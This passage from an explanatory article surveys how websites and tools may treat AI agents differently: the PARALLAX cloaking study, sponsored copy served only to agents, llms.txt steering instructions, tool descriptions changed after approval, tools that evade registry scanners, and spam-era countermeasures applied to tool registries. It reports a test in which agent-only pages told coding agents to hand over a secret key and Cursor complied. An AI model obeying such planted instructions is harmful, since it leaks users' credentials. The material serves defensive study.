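They started with a list of the 10,000 most popular domains and obtained usable results for 4,705 separate sites. From each site they took the homepage and up to two other pages, and they requested every page under 15 identities, including the names that OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's software uses. In the main test, nearly all requests were otherwise identical, so any consistent difference in the responses had to come from the name.

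Each page received 18 requests in about a minute. The 15 identities came in random order between two fetches as the Chrome browser, and a third Chrome fetch took a random place among them. PARALLAX then calculated how far the agent's copy had moved from the browser's:

$$\Delta=\min\{\delta(r_1,a),\,\delta(r_2,a)\}-\delta(r_1,r_2)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's copy, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the first and last Chrome copies. $\delta$ is the share of all the five-word runs in two copies that appear in only one of them. Suppose the Chrome copies of a weather page differ by 0.10, and the agent's copy differs from them by 0.13 and 0.20. Then $\Delta$ is 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03, which is below the study's threshold of 0.05, so the page passes. This refines Wu and Davison's subtraction by using the agent's difference from whichever Chrome copy is closer.

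One added sentence barely changes $\Delta$ on a long page. A second measure, $E$, therefore counts the words in sentences that neither Chrome copy contains, minus the number that one Chrome copy typically adds relative to the other.

The third Chrome fetch, $r_3$, sets the thresholds. PARALLAX treats it as if it were another agent, although any difference it shows must be ordinary change. The thresholds $\tau_\Delta$ and $\tau_E$ have to satisfy

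$$\Pr\big[\Delta(r_3)>\tau_\Delta\ \text{or}\ E(r_3)>\tau_E\ \text{on any page of a site}\big]\le 0.01$$

so that at most 1% of sites raise a false alarm. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the sites and tested them on the other half, where the false alarm rate was 0.9%. This calibration matters a lot. If they had counted every difference in text, they would have flagged 7.2% of sites for Chrome itself and 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI names, so nearly all of the apparent cloaking would have been noise. On test pages with planted changes, PARALLAX found 97% of them, but only 42% of the smallest deletions.

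### Refusals are common, altered pages less so

The table shows the share of sites that refused each name or sent it altered text, when the requests came from a university network.

| Name given | Refused | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third fetch) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
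| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

When fetching a page for a user, Anthropic's software gives the name Claude-User and OpenAI's gives ChatGPT-User. ClaudeBot and GPTBot collect training data. The unknown bot got altered text on 2.9% of sites, and an AI name raised that share by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the alterations mostly had little to do with AI. Some sites send a shorter version to anything that isn't a browser.

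Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver pages for many sites and filter their traffic, serve 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Most of the refusals also went beyond the sites' public rules. When a site refused software that fetches pages for users, its robots.txt file, which lists where crawlers may go, allowed the visit 88% of the time.

These rates depend on where the request comes from. On a smaller set of homepages, sites refused 16.0% of ChatGPT-User requests from a home connection and 11.9% of those from an Australian data centre.

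### Why the real fetcher got in

Anyone can put "Claude-User" in a request. In an October interview, Google's Gary Illyes pointed out that posing as Googlebot takes about 30 seconds and advised sites to check the network address as well (Schwartz, 2026, *Gary Illyes From Google*). Anthropic publishes the addresses its fetcher uses. Chen and colleagues' requests came from other addresses, so a site that checked had good reason to treat them as an impostor's.

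They then requested 326 pages through Anthropic's own fetcher, including 180 that sites had refused to serve to their unverified copy. The real fetcher received 77% of those 180. It declined to open another 14% because of the sites' stated preferences, and sites blocked only 2%. The refusals in the table are therefore mostly a response to the copy's unverified identity. The real fetcher also runs different software, which may explain part of the gap, and they didn't test any other company's fetcher.

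A small developer's agent that honestly gives an AI name has no published addresses to back it up. When Chen and colleagues' software called itself Chrome instead, 61% of the refusals disappeared, which rewards agents for lying about what they are. A refusal can also distort an agent's choice without any deceptive text, because an agent that can't open one shop's page will probably recommend something from the shops it can read.

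### Pages with advertisements for AI

Chen and colleagues found only four sites that served text addressed to AI systems but didn't serve it to browsers. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and another added an introduction for AI readers to its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, answered requests under every AI name with a page that included sponsored copy from a bank, while browsers and Googlebot got the page without that copy.

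The study doesn't name the publisher, but links the finding to a reported case at *Time* magazine. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* (2026) names Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute as early buyers. The ads are lists of questions and answers about the brand, labeled as sponsored. The co-founder of Mobian, which produces the ads, told Digiday that influencing ChatGPT might matter more than influencing a person, because one change could affect what it tells everyone.

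*How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026) found an advertisement on about a quarter of the agent pages. It came before the article and took up 41% to 70% of the page's data. Its label appears only at the top, so if a retrieval system splits the page, the model could receive an answer about which banks charge no fees without any sign that a bank paid for it.

Lane at first wrongly concluded that *Time* blocked GPTBot, because requests sent under that name from curl, a command-line download program, failed. A Python program using the same name received the page and the advertisement. *Time*'s network apparently checks whether the software behaves like the bot it claims to be. PARALLAX avoids this mistake by changing the name while keeping the software the same.

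Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* reports that *The Economist* and another large news publisher are also trying separate versions for agents. A separate version creates a place for text that human readers don't see, even if it contains no advertising and deceives no one.

### What llms.txt files tell models to say

A site can also address models openly. The llms.txt file is a public page that describes a site to AI systems, and 17% of the domains in the study had one. About 70 sites used the file to steer models, instructing them how to describe the site, to prefer the site's own pages to outside sources, or to recommend a particular product when a user asked a general question.

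Chen and colleagues tested 66 of these instructions on six open models. They wrote 118 questions that the instructions might affect and gave each model the homepage and the file, with the instruction either present or removed. Answers matched the instruction 56.9% of the time when it was present and 50.0% of the time when it was removed. The rate without the instruction was probably high because sites said the same things elsewhere. The instruction itself added only about 7 percentage points, and warning the models that the text was untrusted hardly changed that.

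The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and a stronger one might respond differently. A real agent might never open the file. Still, instructions in llms.txt are a much easier problem than cloaking, because anybody can read the file. An agent could tell its user that the site asks AI systems to recommend its premium plan.

### A separate web for agents

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) tested a hostile version of cloaking. The test site showed people ordinary programming documentation, but visitors detected as agents got a page telling them to first prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding program Cursor complied when running each of the three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper doesn't report how many times the test ran, but one success is enough to show that the attack can work.

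Agents are also easy to recognise because many identify themselves by name, connect from known data centres or leave traces of the automation software they run on.

PARALLAX found nothing like this attack in use, which is reassuring about popular sites, but those are a poor place to look for it. The old cloakers concentrated on searches for drugs and luxury goods, so a survey of well-known homepages would have missed most of their work. Chen and colleagues also sampled less popular sites, but only from the top million, so the sample may leave out newly registered spam domains. A more revealing test would be to run PARALLAX on the pages that agents retrieve for lucrative requests, such as those for loans or software downloads.

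The published measurements also cover about one week in October. On one day in April 2011, cloaking in Google's trending results reached 2.2%, twice the spring average. The share of cloaked results that redirected visitors rose from 11% to 41%, then fell to 9%, within five months. A short campaign aimed at agents could easily start and end between two surveys.

PARALLAX compares only text, so it can't detect a swapped image, a link that leads somewhere else or a price shown in a picture. It also doesn't fill in forms or go through a checkout, where a site might quote agents a higher price.

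The most serious gap may be that PARALLAX can miss sites that reserve special content for verified agents. Many sites already check an agent's address before letting it in, and they could use the same check to decide what to show it. PARALLAX would then get the ordinary page whichever agent it claimed to be. Only the 326 requests made through Anthropic's fetcher could have detected such a site, and even those would have missed a page meant only for ChatGPT.

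### Tools that change after approval

Invernizzi and colleagues noted that advertisers might get past a check by showing a harmless page at inspection and changing it later. A tool's developer can do this without having to recognise who is checking, because the developer's server can send a new description at any time. A user might approve `get_weather` on Monday, and by Friday its description might contain an instruction to include the contents of a private file with every request. The model would read that instruction, probably without the user seeing it.

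Version pinning is the usual remedy. When the user approves a tool, the agent's software stores a fingerprint of its name, description and inputs. Before each later use, it checks that

$$H(\text{current listing})=H(\text{approved listing})$$

$H$ is a function that turns text of any length into a short code, and in practice any edit to the text changes the code. If the codes differ, the software stops and requests approval again.

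Invernizzi and colleagues proposed something similar for search. The search engine would attach a short summary of a page's content to each link, and the browser would compare that summary with the page it received. They worried about false alarms on news sites, which change all day. The idea should work better for tools, because the description of a weather service rarely needs to change from day to day.

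Pinning protects only what the fingerprint covers. For a skill or program on the user's computer, that can include the code, which would stop someone with a stolen developer account from pushing a malicious update unnoticed. A remote server's description can stay the same while the program behind it changes. The skill that gave Air Security control of 26,000 agents would also have passed the check, because its files never changed, only the web page they pointed to.

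Pinning to an approved version also leaves the user with that version's security flaws until somebody approves the next one. If updates are frequent, many people will approve them without reading them.

### Tools that behave well only when tested

A malicious tool can evade a registry's scanner the way cloaked sites evade Googlebot. If the scanner always connects from the same addresses, or always sends the same request, such as one for the weather in Tokyo, the tool can detect it and return harmless responses.

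The registry could adapt the cloaking test by sending the same request twice from its known scanner and once from an account that looks like an ordinary customer's. It would then check whether the customer's result differs from the scanner's results by more than those two differ from each other. For weather, the requests have to go out at nearly the same moment because forecasts change. The test checks only whether the scanner and the customer get the same forecasts, not whether the forecasts are good.

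One check isn't enough for a tool that misbehaves only occasionally. If it does so on 1% of calls, chosen at random, the chance that 100 unannounced calls will include at least one bad one is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63$$

With 300 calls, the chance rises to 95%. But if a tool attacked only accounts with a long history or money in them, no number of new test accounts would reveal it. Developers could also share lists of known test accounts, just as cloakers bought lists of crawler addresses.

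The tool's answer may not reveal the harm. Rankaj, the weather skill on ClawHub, returned real forecasts while it sent the user's keys to an attacker. A tester would have to watch which files a skill opened and where it sent data. Outsiders can't see what a remote tool's server does with the information it receives. Zychlinski suggests decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site asks for data it shouldn't have. A registry could extend this by giving a decoy a fake key and watching whether anyone tries to use it.

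Tools that send mail or place orders are the hardest to test because every call has a real effect. Testers could use dummy accounts, but these are easier to recognise than real ones.

### Signed requests

Signed requests could let small developers prove who they are without owning a block of addresses. The operator of an agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Chen and colleagues recommend this approach, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a draft for it in September 2026. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a signature would get an agent past the refusals. A signature proves who sent a request, but a site may still turn away an operator it doesn't recognize.

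Signatures would also make agents easier to single out. A site that cloaks for ChatGPT-User today risks showing the special version to a researcher using that name. If OpenAI signed its requests, the site could save that version for signed requests, which a researcher without OpenAI's key couldn't make. Zychlinski instead recommends that agents vary their technical details to blend in with human visitors. That would frustrate cloakers, but also honest sites that want to limit automated traffic.

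A company could reduce this problem by having its agents sign their normal visits, then fetching a sample of the same pages again while posing as an ordinary browser. Chen and colleagues recommend this second fetch for AI search services, which could then flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. Some site owners will object to undeclared visits, and in one of the study's tests about 10% of sites refused a simple program identified as Chrome.

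Users' own browsers would get past most such filters. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that volunteers' browsers could anonymously report short summaries of the pages they receive. Comparing these reports with the pages agents receive could reveal cloaking aimed at agents, if enough people were willing to share some information about what they read.

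## Did penalties and takedowns make spam unprofitable?

Penalties and takedowns cost spammers some income but mostly didn't make spam unprofitable. A spammer who lost a domain or a hacked page could usually replace it cheaply, often within days. Spammers had much more trouble replacing a bank that would process their payments or a scam that the police had shut down. Tool registries mostly remove listings, which are even cheaper to replace than domains.

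### What a lost domain costs

A spammer's profit is roughly

$$\text{profit}=v\,r\,m-n\,c$$

Here $v$ is the number of visits the spammer would get if nobody interfered, $r$ is the share of visits that end in a sale, and $m$ is the margin on each sale. Defenders remove $n$ sites, and $c$ is the cost of replacing each one, including the sales lost in the meantime.

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues) gives most of these numbers for shops that sold counterfeit luxury goods. A fake handbag sold for about $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. One shop selling fake Chanel bags had left its visitor statistics public. It received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014 and took about one order for every 151 visits, or some 620 orders worth up to $142,000 before shipping and fees. The true figure is probably lower, because the shops issued order numbers before customers paid.

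A new domain cost a few dollars, so the margin on one bag would have paid for dozens. Lost sales would have cost the shop far more. On these figures it made up to $2,300 a day, so a takedown would have cost its owners up to $2,300 if they could undo it in a day, and up to $69,000 if it kept them out of business for 30 days.

### Demotions, labels and seizures

To see how interventions affected sales, the researchers chose 100 search terms for each of 16 brands or product types and ran them on Google every day from November 2013 to July 2014. In the top 100 results for each search, they found a total of 2.7 million that led to about 7,500 shops selling counterfeits, mostly through doorway pages on hacked sites. A classifier using the pages' code linked 58% of these results to 52 campaigns.

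The researchers estimated sales by starting orders and abandoning them at the payment page. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so if one test order was number 1,000 and another a week later was number 1,070, other customers had started 69 orders in between.

Demotion seems to have worked when it was nearly complete. In December 2013 a campaign called KEY lost most of its top 100 search results, and Google labelled half of the remaining ones as hacked. Orders slowed, and KEY's shops then stopped processing them. Google may not have caused this, since KEY's operators may have stopped promoting their pages.

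For most of March 2014, another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds further down, and its orders held steady. An agent's tool search may return only three to five tools, so the same demotion should hurt a tool more than it hurt these shops.

Google's warning that a site "may be hacked" appeared on only 2.5% of the poisoned results. Google normally attached it to the result for a site's front page, while the doorway was often a page deeper in the site. Adding the warning to every result from the same sites would have raised the number of warnings by half. Where the researchers could estimate the delay, spammers had an average of 13 to 32 days before the warning appeared.

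Brand owners went to court, and two firms acting for them seized nearly 40,000 domains in a little over two years. But the researchers saw seizures at only 290 of the shops they tracked, or 3.9%. Those shops had been in the search results for an average of seven to ten weeks before the seizures.

After 187 of the 290 seizures, the campaign sent its visitors to a new shop. The switch took an average of 7 days after one firm's seizures and 15 after the other's, and in one case less than 24 hours. The owners of the Chanel shop had already moved their visitors to a second domain when the first was seized on 11 July. A seizure could cost the brand 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain cost the spammer.

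### A spam network that nobody bothered

The small number of hacked sites in one spam network suggests that its operators faced little pressure. For *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated GR, a network of hacked websites that linked to one another to rank for trending searches and sent visitors to scams. Email spam networks of the time used tens or hundreds of thousands of machines and replaced thousands a day. GR had an average of 695 active sites and used only 1,497 in total over nine months.

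GR's operators had written a fallback in case they lost the server that directed infected sites to their controller, but apparently hadn't needed it. The researchers told nearly 70 site owners that their sites were infected, and only seven removed the infection. The others may not have believed the warning, because GR's software showed owners the original page.

GR could fill the results for a search within 24 hours, but Google took more than 48 hours to start reacting. Interest in a trending topic fades quickly, so the operators may have made much of their profit by then. For ten days in April 2011, GR accounted for 58% of the cloaked results the researchers found in trending searches.

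GR sent most of its visitors to fake antivirus programs. Around June 2011 the FBI acted against that industry, and the number of GR's results that redirected visitors fell to almost nothing. The operators then tried malware downloads, pirated software and pay-per-click advertising, but GR never regained its earlier activity level, and by December it had stopped redirecting visitors. The timing doesn't prove that the FBI's action was the cause, but losing the most profitable scam would plausibly hurt more than losing a few hacked sites.

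One hacked site can be worth very little to an attacker. *deSEO*, by John, Yu and colleagues, describes an attack in which more than 5,000 domains attracted over 81,000 visits, or about 16 each, so losing one would have made little difference.

### Faster clean-up, more hacked sites

Defenders got faster, but attackers made up for it by hacking more sites. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) collected more than 5 million Google results between April 2010 and September 2013, mostly for searches about drugs, and looked for hacked sites that redirected visitors to unlicensed pharmacies.

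The median time before a hacked site was cleaned or dropped out of the results fell from about 30 days to about 15, while the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four. If attackers use four times as many sites and each lasts half as long, about twice as many are active at any moment. The share of results that redirected visitors also roughly doubled, from about 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of the results. The periods don't match exactly, but the link between the number of active sites and the share of redirecting results is plausible.

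Changes to Google and to browsers had mixed effects:

| Change | Share of results that redirected visitors |
|---|---|
| February 2011: Google's Panda update demotes low-quality pages | Fell 2.3 points within a month, then rose 15.5 points between April and June |
| October 2011 to March 2012: Google gradually stops telling sites what a visitor searched for | Rose 9.9 points |
| July 2012 to January 2013: Firefox, Safari and Chrome adopt encrypted search by default | Stopped growing, then fell by about 20 points |

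Many hacked sites used the visitor's search terms to decide whom to redirect, so the second change should have hurt them. But Google announced it well in advance so that honest sites could prepare, which also warned the attackers. The browser changes may have hurt them more because they hid the search terms from most sites at once. Leontiadis and colleagues can't confirm that, and some attackers seem to have switched to redirects that the study's software couldn't detect.

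Defenders also put the most pressure on hacked sites, which were the easiest part of the operation to replace. Many hacked sites sent visitors to a traffic broker, a server that passed them on to a pharmacy. Among sites seen for at least two days, the median hacked site lasted 34 days, the median pharmacy 59 and the median broker 86. Yet only seven hosting networks supported more than ten brokers a day. When an American provider apparently shut its brokers down in 2013, some of them moved to the Netherlands. Leontiadis and colleagues therefore recommend that the hosting networks act together, but nobody had tested this.

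### Banks were harder to replace

Spammers could replace domains more easily than payment services. In a large sample of goods advertised by email spam around 2011, three banks handled the payments for more than 95%. Domains bought in bulk cost under a dollar each, but a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took at least five days to arrange, and payment processors held back some of the shop's takings as security.

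McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how investigators use this weakness. They buy something from a counterfeit shop, trace the merchant account that takes the payment, and complain to Visa or Mastercard.

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks but did not always force them to close. The table shows what happened to the next orders after a merchant account for drugs or pirated software stopped being used in 2011 and 2012.

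| Next orders | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Didn't go through | 21% | 18% |

A large seller forced to change banks could forfeit more than $1 million in withheld revenue. Complaints worked best against pirated software, where one manufacturer pursued every new account it could find. Orders stopped going through after 6 of 16 complaints, and in late 2011 one large sales program told its partners that it was closing until it could find another bank.

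Payment processors that served counterfeiters also adapted. According to McCoy, they combined ordinary fraud checks with shared blacklists to refuse investigators' test purchases while letting real customers pay. This is much like cloaking, except that the target is an investigator instead of a search crawler.

A tool marketplace that collects fees for developers could hold money back, as the processors do. If it paid developers 60 days late, it could keep everything a fraudulent tool had earned in the 60 days before someone reported it. Unlike a flat deposit, the sum at risk would grow with the tool's use. But delayed payment wouldn't deter anyone who steals directly from users, as the ClawHavoc attackers did. It would also be hard on small developers, who have bills to pay in the meantime.

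### How long a ranking update helps

Ranking updates cost a search company much less per site than lawsuits or test purchases, because one update affects the whole index. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues checked whether the benefits last. They ran 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. After a first round in August 2022, they repeated the searches about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period with eleven substantial Google updates.

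Affiliate links earn a site a commission when a reader clicks or buys. In the study, 29% of the pages Google returned had such links, compared with 2.35% in a large general collection of web pages. Higher-ranked pages had more of them on average. Honest reviewers use affiliate links too, so these pages aren't necessarily spam, but the pattern shows that there is money to be made from ranking well.

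Spam sites often disappeared from Google's results soon after an update. Larger sites that mass-produced low-quality reviews also dropped out, but often only for a while, and pages with many affiliate links slowly regained ground between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect of Google's updates noticeable but mostly short-lived.

Google had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year studied than at the start. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. But the pages' vocabulary became more repetitive on all three search engines, so the remaining pages weren't necessarily better.

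The study tracked websites rather than their owners, so when a spam site vanished, its owner may have given up or started another one. A site that lasts only two months can be profitable if it costs little to fill with text, and language models have made producing that text much cheaper since 2023.

### Google's 2026 rules

Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but Southern points to Cornell Tech research on why this is hard to enforce at the source. For example, Google can demote a spammer's own site, but if it demotes a Reddit thread because of a planted comment, it also makes the genuine advice there harder to find.

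Google's policies describe what it intends to punish but not how often it succeeds, and Google itself reported the gains from SpamBrain, its spam detection system. In an outside measurement, the search consultant Lily Ray found that citations of self-ranking lists, in which a company compares products and puts its own first, fell by 38%.

That drop is substantial but probably not enough to make the lists unprofitable. A list that earned a company $1,000 a month would still bring in $620 if income fell in proportion, and a language model can write another list for a few cents. The drop may also have other causes, since AI search services often change how they choose sources. A stronger test would compare self-ranking lists with independent lists on the same subjects over the same weeks.

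### Removed skills come back

Unlike the luxury brands, a registry can remove a listing without going to court, but it has to find the malicious listings first. MalSkills, a system for detecting malicious skills, flagged 620 skills, of which 400 proved to be malicious. Of those 400, 262 were new finds in registries that already had security checks.

About two-thirds of the confirmed cases had gone unnoticed until then. Nobody could confirm that the other 220 flagged skills were malicious. A few of them may be, but automatic removal would also hurt some honest developers. These figures also don't show how many malicious skills MalSkills missed.

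Attackers have republished removed skills under new names. A counterfeiter who lost a shop had to buy a new domain and redirect the doorways to it, while a skill's developer can upload the same files again for free. The new copy starts without downloads or ratings, which hurts a skill that had a following but hardly matters to an attacker who relies on a name that people type by mistake or a description that matches many requests.

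The removal also doesn't by itself delete copies that users have already installed. A fake weather skill that steals passwords may need to run only once. A registry can reduce the damage by warning everyone who installed the skill and telling their software to disable it.

Wang and colleagues recommended that defenders target whole campaigns instead of single sites, and registries are well placed to do this. A registry could compare each newly uploaded skill with those it has removed, checking their instructions, their code and the servers they contact. An attacker can use a language model to reword the instructions in seconds, but a new server costs money and takes time to set up.

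The counterfeit study suggests that this kind of matching can work. Trained on 491 hand-labelled pages, its classifier assigned pages to the right one of 52 campaigns 86.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% for random guessing. Many campaigns were identifiable because they reused their own page templates. Skill developers might also reuse code without thinking about it, although they would presumably stop once registries began to look for it.

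### When sellers have a reason to hold back

Competitors can punish one another too. Nestaas and colleagues tested a dilemma in which each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did. But if the same sellers compete every week, an attack one week may bring retaliation the next. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose an AI search engine recommends two shops equally, and they split $200 a week. Either shop can add a prompt injection to its page for $5 a week, and it works 80% of the time. If only one injection works, that shop gets all the sales. If both work, they contradict each other and the engine recommends neither shop. If neither works, the shops split the sales as before. One shop's expected weekly income is then:

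| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shop holds back | $100 | $20 |
| Shop attacks | $175 | $31 |

In a single week, attacking pays better in both columns. Now suppose each shop holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks every week from then on. A shop that attacks first gains $75 in the first week but loses $69 in every later week, compared with what it would have earned if both had held back. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the shop cares about the future. Restraint pays if

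$$\delta\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

where $\delta$ is the value a shop puts on a dollar next week relative to a dollar now. $T$ is the income from attacking alone, $R$ the income when both hold back, and $P$ the income when both attack. Here the threshold is 75/144, or 0.52. The next table shows how it changes with the attack's success rate and cost.

| Attack works | Weekly cost | Gain in the first week | Loss in each later week | Lowest $\delta$ for restraint |
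|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5 | $75 | $69 | 0.52 |
| 40% | $5 | $35 | $21 | 0.63 |
| 40% | $20 | $20 | $36 | 0.36 |
| 10% | $5 | $5 | $6 | 0.45 |

Raising the cost of an attack makes restraint easier, but lowering its success rate doesn't always. A filter that cuts the success rate from 80% to 40% makes an attack less tempting, but it weakens the rival's retaliation even more, so the threshold for restraint rises. Only a much better filter brings the threshold back down, and at a 5% success rate the attack is no longer profitable. A mediocre filter could therefore plausibly lead to more attacks, though the exact numbers depend on the assumptions, especially that two successful attacks cancel out.

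This model counts penalties as a cost. A 10% chance each week of a $150 penalty adds $15 to an attacker's expected weekly cost, which is the difference between the second and third rows. However, an attacker who can return under a new name may never pay the penalty.

New names also lower $\delta$, because $\delta$ includes the chance that the seller will still be in business under the same name next week. The counterfeit campaigns were at their peak for an average of 51 days. A developer who has spent years on a weather tool has a lot to lose from retaliation, but someone who plans to abandon a listing within a week has almost nothing to lose.

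Slow detection weakens restraint as well. If the rival takes $k$ weeks to notice an attack, the attacker collects the higher income for all $k$ weeks, and the condition becomes

$$\delta^{k}\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With a 40% success rate and a $5 cost, a delay of eight weeks raises the lowest $\delta$ needed for restraint from 0.63 to 0.94. The counterfeit shops lasted about eight weeks before a seizure.

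The developers of several hundred weather tools can't watch each other the way two shopkeepers can. A developer whose requests drop may not know which rival caused it, or whether any rival did, and retaliation would hurt honest developers along with the one who cheated. A registry has every version of every description, and possibly the selection figures, so it could punish only the developer who cheated.

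## Can tools be ranked by results instead of descriptions?

Agents and registries can rank tools by results when someone can check the result soon after the call. For example, a forecast or a converted file gives them evidence that the developer didn't write. Results are a poor guide when harm appears late, when nobody can grade the advice, or when few people use the tool. Strangers can also fake the records if anyone can report an outcome.

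### What clicks told Google

Search engines gathered evidence of how well pages performed by watching what searchers did. Search Engine World's *Necessary Evil* quotes Udi Manber, a former head of search quality at Google, as saying that click data affects the ranking. In his example, 80% of people click the second result and 10% click the first, so Google eventually swaps them.

The court's 2024 findings in the antitrust case United States v. Google describe a system called Navboost, which records which results people click after each query. Google trains it on 13 months of data. According to a court document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google also records how long people hover over a link and how quickly they return from a page. Someone who returns within seconds probably didn't find the answer there.

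Clicks are biased, though, because people click what is ranked high. Thorsten Joachims and colleagues showed this in 2005 by secretly swapping Google's top two results for some of their test subjects, who still clicked the first one more often. A common correction assumes that

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{seen})\times P(\text{click if seen})$$

Suppose every user sees the top result and 30% click it, while only 20% see the fifth result and 8% of all users click it. The fifth result is probably better, because 40% of the users who saw it clicked. A search engine can estimate how often users see each position by occasionally shuffling the results.

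Fake clicks are the other problem. In 2014 the search marketer Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click a particular page, which reportedly rose from seventh place to first within hours. *What is NavBoost?*, an anonymous guide, describes a countermeasure called squashing, which gives each additional click less weight, so 10,000 fake clicks help a page much less than ten times as much as 1,000 do. Squashing limits the effect of a large click farm, but it does little to stop a small one from targeting a rare query.

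Ranking tools by how often they are called would repeat these problems, since GPT-4.1 heavily favoured the first of two identical tools. Success rates are better evidence, because a tool's place in the list doesn't change whether its forecast is right.

### Testing tools directly

A registry can send every weather tool the same requests and record its accuracy, speed, price and failure rate. Most MCP benchmarks grade the models that call the tools rather than the tools. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), for example, compares models on 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real servers.

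*Evaluation Report on MCP Servers* (2025) compared servers, including several that search the web. Accuracy was 64% with Bing's server and 10% with DuckDuckGo's. The fastest servers took less than 15 seconds on average, and the slowest took 231. However, a failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *NetMCP* (2025), a platform for testing server selection, counts any delay over one second as an outage.

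Testing also has to avoid causing damage. An automatic tester can safely ask for the weather in Tokyo, but it shouldn't send trial requests to a tool that might delete files. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* found no safety labels on 58.8% of tools.

### How many calls does it take?

Suppose one weather tool succeeds on 95% of requests and another on 85%. After ten calls to each, the worse tool will be ahead 11% of the time and level 25% of the time. The usual formula for the number of calls needed per tool is

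$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when the tools are equally good. With rates of 95% and 85%, $n$ is about 138. With rates of 95% and 94%, it is about 8,200, but a gap that small hardly matters for weather.

An agent that learns as it goes can get stuck long before then. Suppose it tries each tool once and afterwards always calls the one with the higher success rate. There is a 4.25% chance (0.05 × 0.85) that the better tool fails its first call and the other succeeds. The agent then never calls the better tool again, because that tool's success rate stays at 0% while the other's, after one success, always stays above 0%.

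Occasional trials keep a worse tool from holding the lead permanently. If the agent sends a random 5% of requests to the trailing tool, the better tool's record should overtake after about nine trials, or 180 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, the trials cause about five extra failures a day once the better tool leads, while a permanent false lead causes 100. *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025) calls this kind of loss regret, which is the gap between the best tool's chance of success and the chosen tool's, added up over all requests.

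### Learning from real requests

Using results from real requests takes less effort than running tests, but the results are harder to compare. One weather tool might get mostly large cities and another mostly remote islands, so a lower success rate could just reflect harder requests. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) borrows a correction from advertising research. The agent records the probability with which it chose each tool, and each outcome gets a weight of one divided by that probability. If the agent sends a tool 5% of city requests and 50% of island requests, a success in a city counts 20 times and one on an island counts twice.

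Li tested a version that combined these weights with a model's predictions, using eleven simulated business tools. In one stable setting, a simpler method that used only predictions was more accurate, with an average error of 0.014 against 0.027. When conditions changed, the simpler method's error rose to 0.095, while the weighted method's was 0.023. Neither method can estimate the value of a tool the agent never tries, unless we assume it resembles tools with a track record.

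Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, built a router that learns which of several interchangeable services to call. Adding up separate points for quality and speed can let a fast, bad service win. Their router therefore divides quality by time:

$$V=\frac{u}{1+\tau/L}$$

Here $u$ is the expected quality of the answer from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is the delay and $L$ is the operator's time budget. A service with quality 0.65 that uses the whole budget scores 0.33, and an instant one with quality 0.1 scores 0.1. The router adds a bonus for services it has little data on, which makes it try them.

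In one test, three services answered yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning. The most accurate service was right 64% of the time, but the fastest was right only 12% of the time.

| How the agent chose | Correct answers | Average delay | Within 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most accurate service | 63–66% | 1.24 s | 70% |
| Learned, with speed offsetting quality | 41–46% | 0.29 s | 100% |
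| Learned, with quality divided by time | 58–63% | 0.65 s | 90% |

The ranges cover three patterns of simulated load. In a small live test where one search service was clearly best, the router did no better than always choosing that service.

Learning from results can also keep descriptions out of the decision. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), a statistical model picks the skill from past use. The language model sorts the request into a subject area and checks whether the user asked for a tool by name. That check uses only the tools' names, so praise in a description can't affect it.

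### Evidence before a skill gets in

Skill registries have good reason to ask for proof that a skill helps. On SkillsBench, which runs agents with and without skills, expert-selected skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On SWE-Skills-Bench, which covers programming, 92 of 98 skills showed no significant effect. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) cites both results and presents a test for deciding which skills to admit to a registry.

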